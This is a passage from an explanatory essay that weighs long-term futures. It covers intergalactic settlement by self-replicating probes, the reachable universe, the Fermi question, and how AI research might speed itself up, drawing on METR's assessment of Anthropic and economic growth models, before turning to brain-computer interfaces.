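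Here artanh(v) is a function that stays close to v at low speeds and grows without limit as v approaches 1. Because the exhaust speed is in the exponent, it strongly affects the starting mass a probe needs. Exhaust from a nuclear fission rocket might reach 4% of the speed of light. To stop from half the speed of light, a fission probe would have to start out about a million times as heavy as its payload, or some 31 tonnes for a 30-gram payload. To stop from 99% of the speed of light, it would have to start out heavier than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each kind of rocket to a speed it can stop from, as the table shows. The last column shows how long the whole swarm would have to run to launch probes at every galaxy in range.

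| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Furthest reach (billion light years) | Galaxies in range | Swarm time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The paper's title comes from the fusion probes. If the replicators weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, launching them would take up to 11,400 years of the swarm's output, which is still short on a cosmic scale. On arrival, each replicator would build its own swarm and send slower probes to the other stars in its galaxy. Two or three generations of probes would be enough to reach almost every star.

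Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and dust as the weakest parts of the design. If fission exhaust were half as fast as they assume, the mass ratio would be squared, and a 30-gram payload would need a probe of about 30 million tonnes. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. They calculate that about 31 probes would have to set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies, and they allow for 40. The number needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion. Dust is also much thicker inside galaxies than between them, so the probes might have to start from staging points outside the Milky Way, thousands of light years from the Sun.

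Radioactive fuel would also decay during the journey. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take at least two billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light years away. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that if a probe's contents can stay inert between stars, they could also stay inert between galaxies. But uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, so a fission probe would arrive with less than a fifth of its fuel. The tritium in Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion fuel has a half-life of only twelve years. A probe might be able to make fresh fuel near its destination, but it would have to do so before slowing down.

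These problems count against the particular designs more than the general idea. Armstrong and Sandberg leave out some options that could help, such as a magnetic sail that brakes against the target galaxy's magnetic field. A civilisation with a star's whole output could still launch the probes if they needed thousands of times more energy than estimated, though not trillions of times more. The engineering case is much stronger for settling the Milky Way alone than for settling billions of galaxies, because shorter distances and slower probes avoid most of the difficulties. Armstrong and Sandberg cite earlier estimates that settling the Milky Way, which has about 250 billion stars, would take between 50 million and a billion years.

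### The reachable universe

Even a perfect probe could not reach most of the galaxies that astronomers can see. The space between distant groups of galaxies is stretching at an accelerating rate, so light that sets out today towards a galaxy far enough away will never reach it. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021), a philosopher who works on existential risk, calls everything that people could still influence the "affectable universe". He gives its radius as 16.5 billion light years, measured by how far away things are now, compared with 46.4 billion for the observable universe. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe are within reach.

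A probe cannot travel as far as light, partly because the expansion of space gradually slows it relative to the galaxies around it. If we combine Ord's radius with Armstrong and Sandberg's distances, probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach about half of the affectable universe, and those launched at 50% about 1.5%.

Astronomers describe the boundary by its redshift, a measure of how much the expansion of space has stretched a galaxy's light. Estimates have changed little in twenty years, from 1.69 in *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić and colleagues, 2005) to about 1.8 in the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). Gott and colleagues also calculated that radio signals from Earth will only ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ of the roughly 6 × 10²² stars in the observable universe.

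The affectable universe is shrinking. In about 150 billion years, light will no longer be able to cross from one group of galaxies to the next. Our Local Group, the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies bound together by gravity, will then be cut off from everything else. Settlements in different groups could continue but could never again affect one another.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejects a strategy of haste because he calculates that the reachable region loses only about one part in five billion each year. That is one or two galaxies a year by Gott and colleagues' count of bright galaxies. A delay of a thousand years would lose only one part in five million of what is available.

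All these limits depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord says the model has strong support but that some evidence casts doubt on it. If the acceleration stopped, the reachable region could be much larger.

### From stars to lives

The number of stars matters to the account mainly because people could live around them. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made the standard estimate of how many people the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups that includes our own, could support. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10 billion biological people, a little more than Earth's present population, the supercluster would have 10²³ people at a time.

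Bostrom's estimate for digital people is far larger. He supposes that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster could run 10³⁸. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay would lose 10³⁸ lives. The figure for the computer comes from an unpublished manuscript and assumes molecular machinery that nobody has built. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković says he thinks the estimate is too low and prefers a figure of around 10⁴⁶, based on the rate at which the universe's entropy increases. Bostrom considered that method too optimistic for a lower bound, because no known technology comes close to using all the energy involved.

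The digital estimate is a quadrillion times the biological one, so how many conscious beings there could be depends heavily on whether software can be conscious. If Pearce is right that digital computers can't be conscious, only the biological figure counts, which is still more than ten trillion times the number of people alive now.

To get from these numbers of people to the value of such a future, Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living, that each additional one makes the outcome better, and that a life counts the same regardless of when it is lived or how many other people exist. The second assumption is the most disputed. On a "person-affecting" view, the people who matter are those who exist or will exist anyway, and failing to create someone does not wrong that person. Bostrom calculates that, on this view, if nobody now alive could live to see space settled, extinction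 would take an average of forty years of life from each of six billion people, the world population he was using. That is a terrible loss, but he puts it in the same broad range as the losses from poverty or disease. On the total view, it would be trivial compared with the loss of 10³⁸ lives a century.

Bostrom says his conclusion would still hold if the future were discounted somewhat, but the discount rate would have to be extremely small. Most of the supercluster is millions of light years away, so nobody could settle it for millions of years. At a rate of 0.01% a year, a benefit a million years from now counts for less than 10⁻⁴³ of the same benefit today, so 10³⁸ lives then would count for less than one life now. Many philosophers think that a life's date should make no difference to its value, which would be a reason not to discount, but the expansion account depends on accepting that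 view almost completely.

Bostrom also gives too little attention to the assumption that the lives would be good. He reasons that a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could provide at least the minimum conditions for a worthwhile life. It probably could, but in Karnofsky's darker scenario the rulers have the means to treat digital people well and don't. The number of lives that would make settlement an immense gain if they were good would make it an immense loss if they were miserable.

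### The empty sky

If spreading through space is so easy, it is strange that nobody seems to have done it. This puzzle is called the Fermi question, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Even if only one star in a billion gave rise to intelligent life, the Milky Way alone would have had hundreds of intelligent species, many of them much older than ours. Armstrong and Sandberg make the question harder by reversing their calculation. Probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from more than 2.5 million galaxies. If they left five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light, they could have come from 388 million.

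One answer is that intelligent life is much rarer than that. Sandberg, Ord and the engineer Eric Drexler argue in a later paper that the apparent paradox comes mostly from treating guesses as known values. Suppose the chance of intelligent life arising around a given star is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in a billion billion billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the average of the two cases is about fifty civilisations, which makes an empty sky seem very surprising. But there is a 50% chance that the second case is true, and then the galaxy is almost certainly empty. Scientists are at least this uncertain about how life begins, so an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise us much.

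Hanson's answer, which he developed with several colleagues, is that expanding civilisations exist but haven't reached us yet. He calls them "grabby aliens" because they take over regions of space and visibly change them. If one started a billion light years away and spread at 99% of the speed of light, it would arrive only about ten million years after the first light that showed it was coming. We would have very little time to see it, so an empty sky is weak evidence that nobody is on the way. The theory also offers an explanation for why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe: grabby civilisations will later fill the places where new species could have evolved.

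If we are alone, our descendants can settle the whole reachable region, but if Hanson is right, they will eventually reach territory held by another civilisation. Armstrong and Sandberg note that being alone makes the future larger and more worth protecting.

Other answers are worse for the expansion account. Civilisations might always destroy themselves first. Armstrong and Sandberg think this is unlikely, because the gap between acquiring dangerous technologies and launching the probes could be only a few decades, and almost every civilisation would have to destroy itself within that gap. Alternatively, some limit might prevent machines from working after a long journey or from copying themselves without people. They think it would be odd for such a limit to stop every species, but a physical limit, such as dust thick enough to stop fast probes, would do so.

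The futurist John Smart suggests that advanced civilisations lose interest in expanding. In his transcension hypothesis, they move into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing until they effectively leave the visible universe. The idea has some appeal, because signals would take years to cross a mind spread over light years. But a civilisation that wanted only to think could still use the energy of other stars to run more minds.

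Armstrong and Sandberg's main reply is that Smart's hypothesis works only if every faction of every civilisation turns inward, though the civilisations have never met and may have nothing in common. Once energy was cheap enough, a single religious group or a few space enthusiasts could launch the probes themselves and fill the sky even if everyone else stayed at home. The reply is weaker if a civilisation can control its own factions, which Armstrong and Sandberg admit is easier when only two or three generations of probes separate the founders from the furthest colony. They also point out that cautious settlers could hide, since we would be unlikely to notice one Dyson sphere in a distant galaxy. The sky could therefore look empty to us even if some civilisations had expanded.

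### Conflict between worlds

Torres accepts that posthumans could settle space, but expects the result to be terrible. In Ćirković's summary of a 2018 paper in *Futures*, Torres argues that settlers would diverge into many species with different bodies, cultures and religions. No government could rule them all across such distances. They would live in what Thomas Hobbes called "warre", a state of constant fear in which each side has reason to arm against the others, even when nobody is fighting. Torres adds that with so many beings, some would probably run simulations full of suffering minds, so expansion would multiply misery as well as happiness.

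Ćirković replies that natural selection made people aggressive, and that beings who reproduce by copying themselves have no reason to keep the trait. An uploaded traveller would have no genes to pass on and plenty of places to go. This would rule out aggression for its own sake, but Hobbes's argument depends on fear, which a perfectly calm and rational being could have good reason to feel. Armstrong and Sandberg don't mean to support Torres, but two of their reasons for expecting civilisations to expand involve mutual suspicion. Each civilisation would rather take the universe first than risk letting someone else have it, and a dominant group might fill space with "police probes" to stop dissidents from escaping.

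Ćirković's argument about logistics is stronger. An attacker who crosses interstellar space arrives years later, far from any supplies, to face a defender who can use the resources of a whole planetary system. The defender can destroy anything worth stealing, and there are billions of undefended stars to take instead. He also dismisses the galaxy-destroying weapons that Torres mentions. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns would release, and the attack would last tens of millions of years.

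An attacker could kill the people on one planet without destroying a galaxy. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne fission probes has about as much energy at launch as 116,000 megatons of TNT, over 2,000 times the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. If it failed to brake and hit an inhabited planet, it would act as a weapon whatever its builders had intended. Defence may be easier than conquest between the stars, but that offers little protection if destruction is easier than either.

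In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that the danger begins within the solar system. He thinks settlements on Mars or among the asteroids would become Earth's rivals, and that the technology for steering an asteroid away from a planet could also steer one into it. Ćirković considers it naive to expect a colony on Mars to lead to deadly conflict, and accuses Torres of treating settlement of the solar system, the galaxy and the universe as if they were the same. Messages within the solar system take only minutes or hours, so its inhabitants could negotiate or share a government much more easily than people on different stars. The distinction is a good one, but it weakens Ćirković's case here, because his logistical argument depends on distances of light years and Mars is close enough to attack.

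Ćirković also argues that posthumans would diverge even if they stayed on Earth, where they could easily reach one another. If diversity leads to war, he says, the same reasoning would justify suppressing it on Earth, by force if necessary, and he finds that conclusion repugnant. Torres could reply that the danger is diversity without a common government, and that such a government might be possible on Earth but not across the galaxy. Ćirković would answer that he fears that kind of government.

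Ćirković argues that the risk of war must be weighed against the risk of staying on one planet, where a single catastrophe could wipe out the species. He cites a traditional estimate that an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction hits Earth about once in a hundred million years. That is a good reason to settle space eventually, but it doesn't justify much urgency, since waiting a thousand years adds a risk of only one in 100,000.

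His last objection is that giving up space would leave it to somebody else. If Torres is right that expansion breeds aggression, a humanity that stayed on Earth would be an easy target for whichever alien faction arrived first. This objection is only as strong as the case that there are aliens close enough to reach Earth. If Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's doubts are justified and nobody else is out there, people on Earth would have reason to fear only the settlers they had sent themselves.

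## Will AI research speed itself up, or will progress stay ordinary?

The expansion account hardly depends on whether superintelligence arrives in 2030 or 2230. The date and the speed matter far more to people who think a few years will decide the future, or who hope to have a brain implant before machines surpass humans. Good's loop and Bostrom's equation allow both for progress that feeds on itself and for progress that dies out. Much of the dispute is now about the value of one number.

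### The threshold at r = 1

Software efficiency is how much useful AI work a given set of computers can do. It rises when researchers find better algorithms, training methods or data. Cumulative research effort is all the research that has gone into the software so far. The number r is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, the effort has to quadruple before efficiency doubles.

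Suppose AI systems do all the research and the hardware stays fixed. When software efficiency doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research in a week. But the next doubling also takes more research. One doubling of efficiency requires 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before it. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives:

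Time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

When r = 1, the extra work and the extra speed cancel out, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. Doublings get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take six months.

| r | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long as the last | 23 days | 2.2 years |
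| 1 | As long as the last | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 7.2 years | 27 years |

At r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 29 months. This is impossible, because a computer performs a finite number of operations a second and every task needs some minimum number of them. Parts of the software may already be near their limits. If a routine uses half of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed. As software approaches these limits, r falls, and once it drops below 1, progress slows down. An explosion would therefore end eventually, and the useful question is how much the software would improve before then.

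### Estimates of r

On a steady growth path, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available figures for both. One estimate is that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year in the main stage of training the largest models. Another, which counts every kind of improvement, is tenfold a year. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the stock of chips grew about 3.3-fold. If research effort tripled each year, 2.5-fold growth in efficiency gives an r of about 0.8, and tenfold growth gives about 2.1. The data are therefore consistent with either explosive progress or progress that fizzles out.

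The case that r is high enough comes mainly from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden put r between about 0.4 and 3.6, with a central guess of 1.2. They gave about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Their central guess is close enough to the threshold that a modest error in the data would reverse the conclusion.

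Hardware would also improve. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats better chip designs and greater chip production as separate feedback loops. These loops make an eventual acceleration more likely, but they would probably run much more slowly than a software-only loop because they require building factories and power stations.

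Robin Hanson argues for acceleration from economic history, without mentioning algorithms. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) he divides the history of the human economy into periods of roughly steady growth. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Each transition made growth between 60 and 300 times faster, and took less time than the economy had previously needed to double. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

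The pattern is striking, but it consists of two jumps, and the figures for prehistory are guesses based on population. It also gives no reason why a third jump should resemble the others. Hanson's history is best read as an answer to people who think a change in the pace of growth would be unprecedented, and we can learn very little about r from it.

### The case for ordinary progress

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad raises several objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion. The first is that very few processes accelerate for long, so anyone who says that AI will keep improving this way until it far exceeds human intelligence needs strong evidence, and he thinks that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom offer little. He then argues that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up with Moore's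 law takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Those figures support Thorstad less than they seem to. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of effort. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of the result (r was about 5), even though ideas were getting harder to find. Software may have a much lower r than chips, but the example shows that diminishing returns alone don't put r below 1. Diminishing returns do mean that progress needs ever more research, which human researchers can supply only by recruiting, while automated researchers might supply it by improving themselves.

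Thorstad also doubts that more resources produce much more intelligence. For decades, chess programs needed exponentially more computing power to gain rating points at a steady rate. A thousandfold gain in efficiency might similarly yield only a somewhat cleverer machine. But it would also let a company run a thousand copies of the machine it already had, and copies alone are enough for the r model. This reply works only up to a point, because a thousand researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results, so they get less than a thousand times as much done as one.

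His remaining objections concern physical limits and bottlenecks. Limits on energy and transistor size guarantee that an explosion would stop somewhere, but not that it would stop near the human level. The bottleneck objection is much stronger. If a research project takes 100 days, and 10 of those are spent on something AI can't speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to run, the project would still take 10 days even if AI did the rest instantly. However much the AI improved, it could make the project at most ten times faster.

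The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied this problem in 2017 using models of the whole economy. They showed that if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, growth depends on the essential tasks that improve most slowly, however productive everything else becomes. Farming, for example, shrank to a small share of the economy because farmers became so much more productive, instead of raising growth in the rest of the economy to match. The same paper describes conditions under which automation does produce explosive growth, so these models alone don't settle the question. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the outcome as a contest between diminishing returns and self-improvement.

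We can add a bottleneck to the r model. If research depends equally on AI labour and on computing power for experiments, doubling the labour on fixed hardware raises research effort by only about 41%, and the threshold for r rises from 1 to 2. At r = 1.5, each doubling would then take about 1.12 times as long as the last, instead of 0.79 times, so progress would slow down rather than explode. A high r is therefore not enough for an explosion unless extra AI labour is also a good substitute for extra experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt to measure how well it substitutes was inconclusive.

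The usual reply is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If an improved algorithm reaches the same result with half as much, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the hardware they have. This is true of many experiments, but researchers sometimes need to know how a method behaves in a very large model, and they may not be able to learn that from a small test. Companies can also use revenue from better AI to buy more chips, but this relieves the bottleneck only as fast as construction allows.

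Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and spreading those products through society, each of which has its own speed limit. Factories gained little when they first adopted electric motors, because owners put one big motor where the steam engine had been. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and retrained workers around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and hospitals, courts or regulators have to be convinced. They also doubt that intelligence is a scale on which a machine can rise far above people. They think the important thing is power over one's surroundings, and that people with good tools already have a great deal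 of it.

This is a good reason to expect the economy to change more slowly than AI models do. It applies much less well to research inside an AI company, which can adopt its own tools within days without needing a regulator's permission. The feedback loop requires only the AI industry to reorganise itself, and people in that industry are unusually keen to do so.

Even so, the loop might make a system superb at AI research inside a data centre without teaching it to run a hospital or win an election. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that the only source is slow, laborious contact with the real world. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which produce economic value. In their model, narrow capabilities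 can accelerate while broad ones do not. They expect the division to be less clear in practice, with fast gains in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and some spillover into other work.

### What outsiders can measure

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January 2026 version of the test, reported that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and could no longer increase that share so quickly.

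It is hard to tell whether that happened, because the best models now exceed what the test can reliably measure. METR considers any result above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and one model had already reached that level by the spring of 2026.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, clearly faster than before spring 2024. It rose by 17 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to the same rate. On this evidence, the pace of AI progress increased once and then held steady. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is even more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat.

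Tests of whole research projects give a similar impression. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which AI agents received the central question of an unpublished conference paper, six days and some computing power. The researchers who had written the real papers reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote everything up without help, but they kept pursuing ideas that weren't working. They also spent less than half their budget, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline. Two papers are a small sample, and the main model, Claude Opus 4.8, is no longer among the best. But judging what to try next is the sort of slow task that could hold up the rest of the research.

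### What METR found inside Anthropic

Outsiders normally see only finished models. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports an estimate of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

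METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If progress became 1.9 times as fast overall, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. This is the best evidence so far that Good's loop is running and has a large effect.

The estimate has several weaknesses. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The tasks have clear answers, so they may exaggerate progress on work without clear answers. Infobae adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. The doubling also depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating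 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one could argue from public models alone that the pace stayed the same apart from a single jump, which would fit the steady rise in Epoch's index.

Outsiders also cannot fully check the result. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but Salvaggio points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that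 Anthropic commissioned the report while preparing to sell shares to the public, when a story about self-improving AI could be worth a lot of money.

Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private one put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had already exceeded that. According to Mowshowitz, the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's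 own early-warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although Claude models also made the ratings. These figures could still be consistent with a modest speed-up. If AI removed 26% of the work entirely and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

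In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People may well exaggerate, but the bottleneck argument predicts a large gap between individual and company-wide gains even if they don't, since a programmer who finishes in an hour may still wait a week for an experiment.

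Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone made each researcher more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. When code becomes easier to write, people write code that they wouldn't have bothered with before, so the average new line is probably less valuable.

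AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them. McCandlish said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that, across the industry, no system a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. This could change soon. According to Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its safety framework.

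### Faster is not the same as self-sustaining

If a company gives its researchers a tool that doubles their speed, and the tool never improves, the company's progress becomes twice as fast and then stays at that rate. Progress keeps accelerating on its own only if each gain in capability raises the rate of progress again, without extra people or chips. People use "recursive self-improvement" for both situations. METR (2026) found that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for research with no humans in it. People can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

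Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on Epoch's index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate, from what companies report about how much AI helps their engineers, that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. A ten-point gain would make research about 2.4 times as productive at 9% a point, and about 4 times as productive at 15%. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", but add that they seem to be getting stronger.

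The METR paper calls this calibration very loose and describes it as a first draft. It depends on companies' reports of how much AI helps, which are among the weakest kinds of evidence. METR's later finding about Anthropic doesn't overturn it, because a twofold speed-up could occur on either side of the threshold. To tell which side AI research is on, researchers would have to observe how the speed-up changes as models improve, while separating out the effects of new staff and new chips.

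*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* clarifies the difference with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. It is the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, and when it is above 1, progress amplifies itself, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. A company that doubles its staff every year can advance very quickly with this number below 1, much as a town can have many cases of a disease that visitors keep bringing in. A company can also pass 1 while its gains are still too small to notice. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence for or against an explosion.

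An acceleration that sustains itself for a while may still stop. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI made that process 100 times as efficient, the total computing power needed would fall from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency would not quite double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It seems likely if AI is best at problems whose solutions are easy to check. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches might be very productive at first, but once it had picked those apples it would be nearly useless until somebody built a taller one.

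Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed the published experiments and found systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. None of the experiments shows reliable acceleration. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. The evidence supports the claim that AI is now making AI research considerably faster in at least one company, but whether the gains will compound or run out is still unknown.

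### Which accounts survive slow progress

An acceleration can matter even if it doesn't sustain itself, because progress could still look much like an explosion for most of a year. If r = 0.7, the feedback loop eventually dies out. But if software efficiency had been doubling every six months and full automation immediately made research eight times as fast, the next doubling would take about three weeks, and six doublings would fit into eleven months instead of three years. Each doubling would take longer than the last, and the eighth would take six months again.

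Such a burst would be enough for some versions of the pivotal-transition account but not others. A lead of a few months could matter a lot during it, but the burst would probably have to go much further for one project to dominate the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse's account requires a century of technological progress in less than a decade, so progress would have to stay at more than ten times its ordinary pace for years. A decade of the twofold acceleration at Anthropic would bring twenty years of progress, and only in AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, even a much larger acceleration in AI research would take decades to transform the rest of the economy, and institutions would have time to adapt. Some early decisions might still have lasting effects, but the long-term outcome would not have to be settled in any one short period.

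The merger account becomes more plausible if progress is slow. Merge Labs expects its work to take decades, which would be too late if superintelligence arrives in five years but might be soon enough if it arrives in fifty. Slow progress would also make the work less urgent, since Musk and Buterin recommend interfaces mainly because they fear people will fall behind.

Succession can happen at almost any speed. Hanson's argument about wages works whether software that can replace workers takes three years to develop or eighty. A slow succession might be harder to notice and resist, because people wouldn't seem to lose control in any single year. But permanent bottlenecks would leave people some essential work and therefore some bargaining power.

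Slow progress would weaken the expansion account less than the others. If r were 0.7 and software took 27 years to improve a thousandfold, the most distant galaxies would still be within reach when Armstrong and Sandberg's probes were ready. A permanent limit on what machines can do would be a much bigger problem for this account than slow progress.

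## Can human minds keep pace with machines by joining them?

No matter how much time people have to develop brain interfaces as AI advances, a person who uses one will still think at human speed. If a woman had a perfect link to an AI system, with no delay or errors, her decisions would reach the machine instantly, but she would still take as long as any human to make them.

### The speed limit on a mixed pair

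If a person does a share h of the steps in a job at her own speed, and machines do the rest s times as fast as she would, then:

Speed-up of the pair = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Suppose a person working with machines has a job that would take her 100 hours alone, and she has to do 5% of it herself. If the machines are 10 times as fast as she is, together they finish about 7 times as fast as she would alone. Machines 100 times as fast raise this to about 17, and machines 1,000 times as fast to 19.6. The speedup can never exceed 20, because her part still takes five hours. Slow experiments limit AI research in the same way. A machine 1,000 times as fast that could also do her part would finish the job in six minutes, while the person and machines together would need just over five hours.

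A brain-computer interface shortens only the part of those five hours that she spends communicating. If she spends one hour reading and typing and four hours thinking, a perfect interface would raise the limit from 20 to 25.

She could also do less of the work. If she did only 0.1% of it, the pair could be up to 1,000 times as fast, and she would spend six minutes on the whole job. She might still be in charge, as a company's board is in charge of work it doesn't do. But a board needs time to check what executives tell it, and she would have six minutes to check work that would have taken her 100 hours. She would therefore have to choose between taking part in the work, which slows it down, and directing work that she mostly can't follow.

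In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raised a different objection. He accepted that implants could connect brains to computers, but argued that healthy people could get most of the benefits from devices outside the body, with far less risk and expense. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the visual cortex is very good at interpreting them. Surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. In one study he cites, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than controls on tests of verbal fluency and memory. He added that sending more data into the brain would hardly help unless the parts that interpret it, which make up most of the brain, were also faster. Anyone who could build replacements for those parts would have built human-level AI, which would work just as well outside the body.

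The medical risks may fall as surgery improves, but the comparison with a screen doesn't depend on them. The comparison is a stronger argument about input than about output, because people take in information through their eyes much faster than they can express it. Musk's complaint is about output, which is also where implants have made the most progress.

### What implants can do

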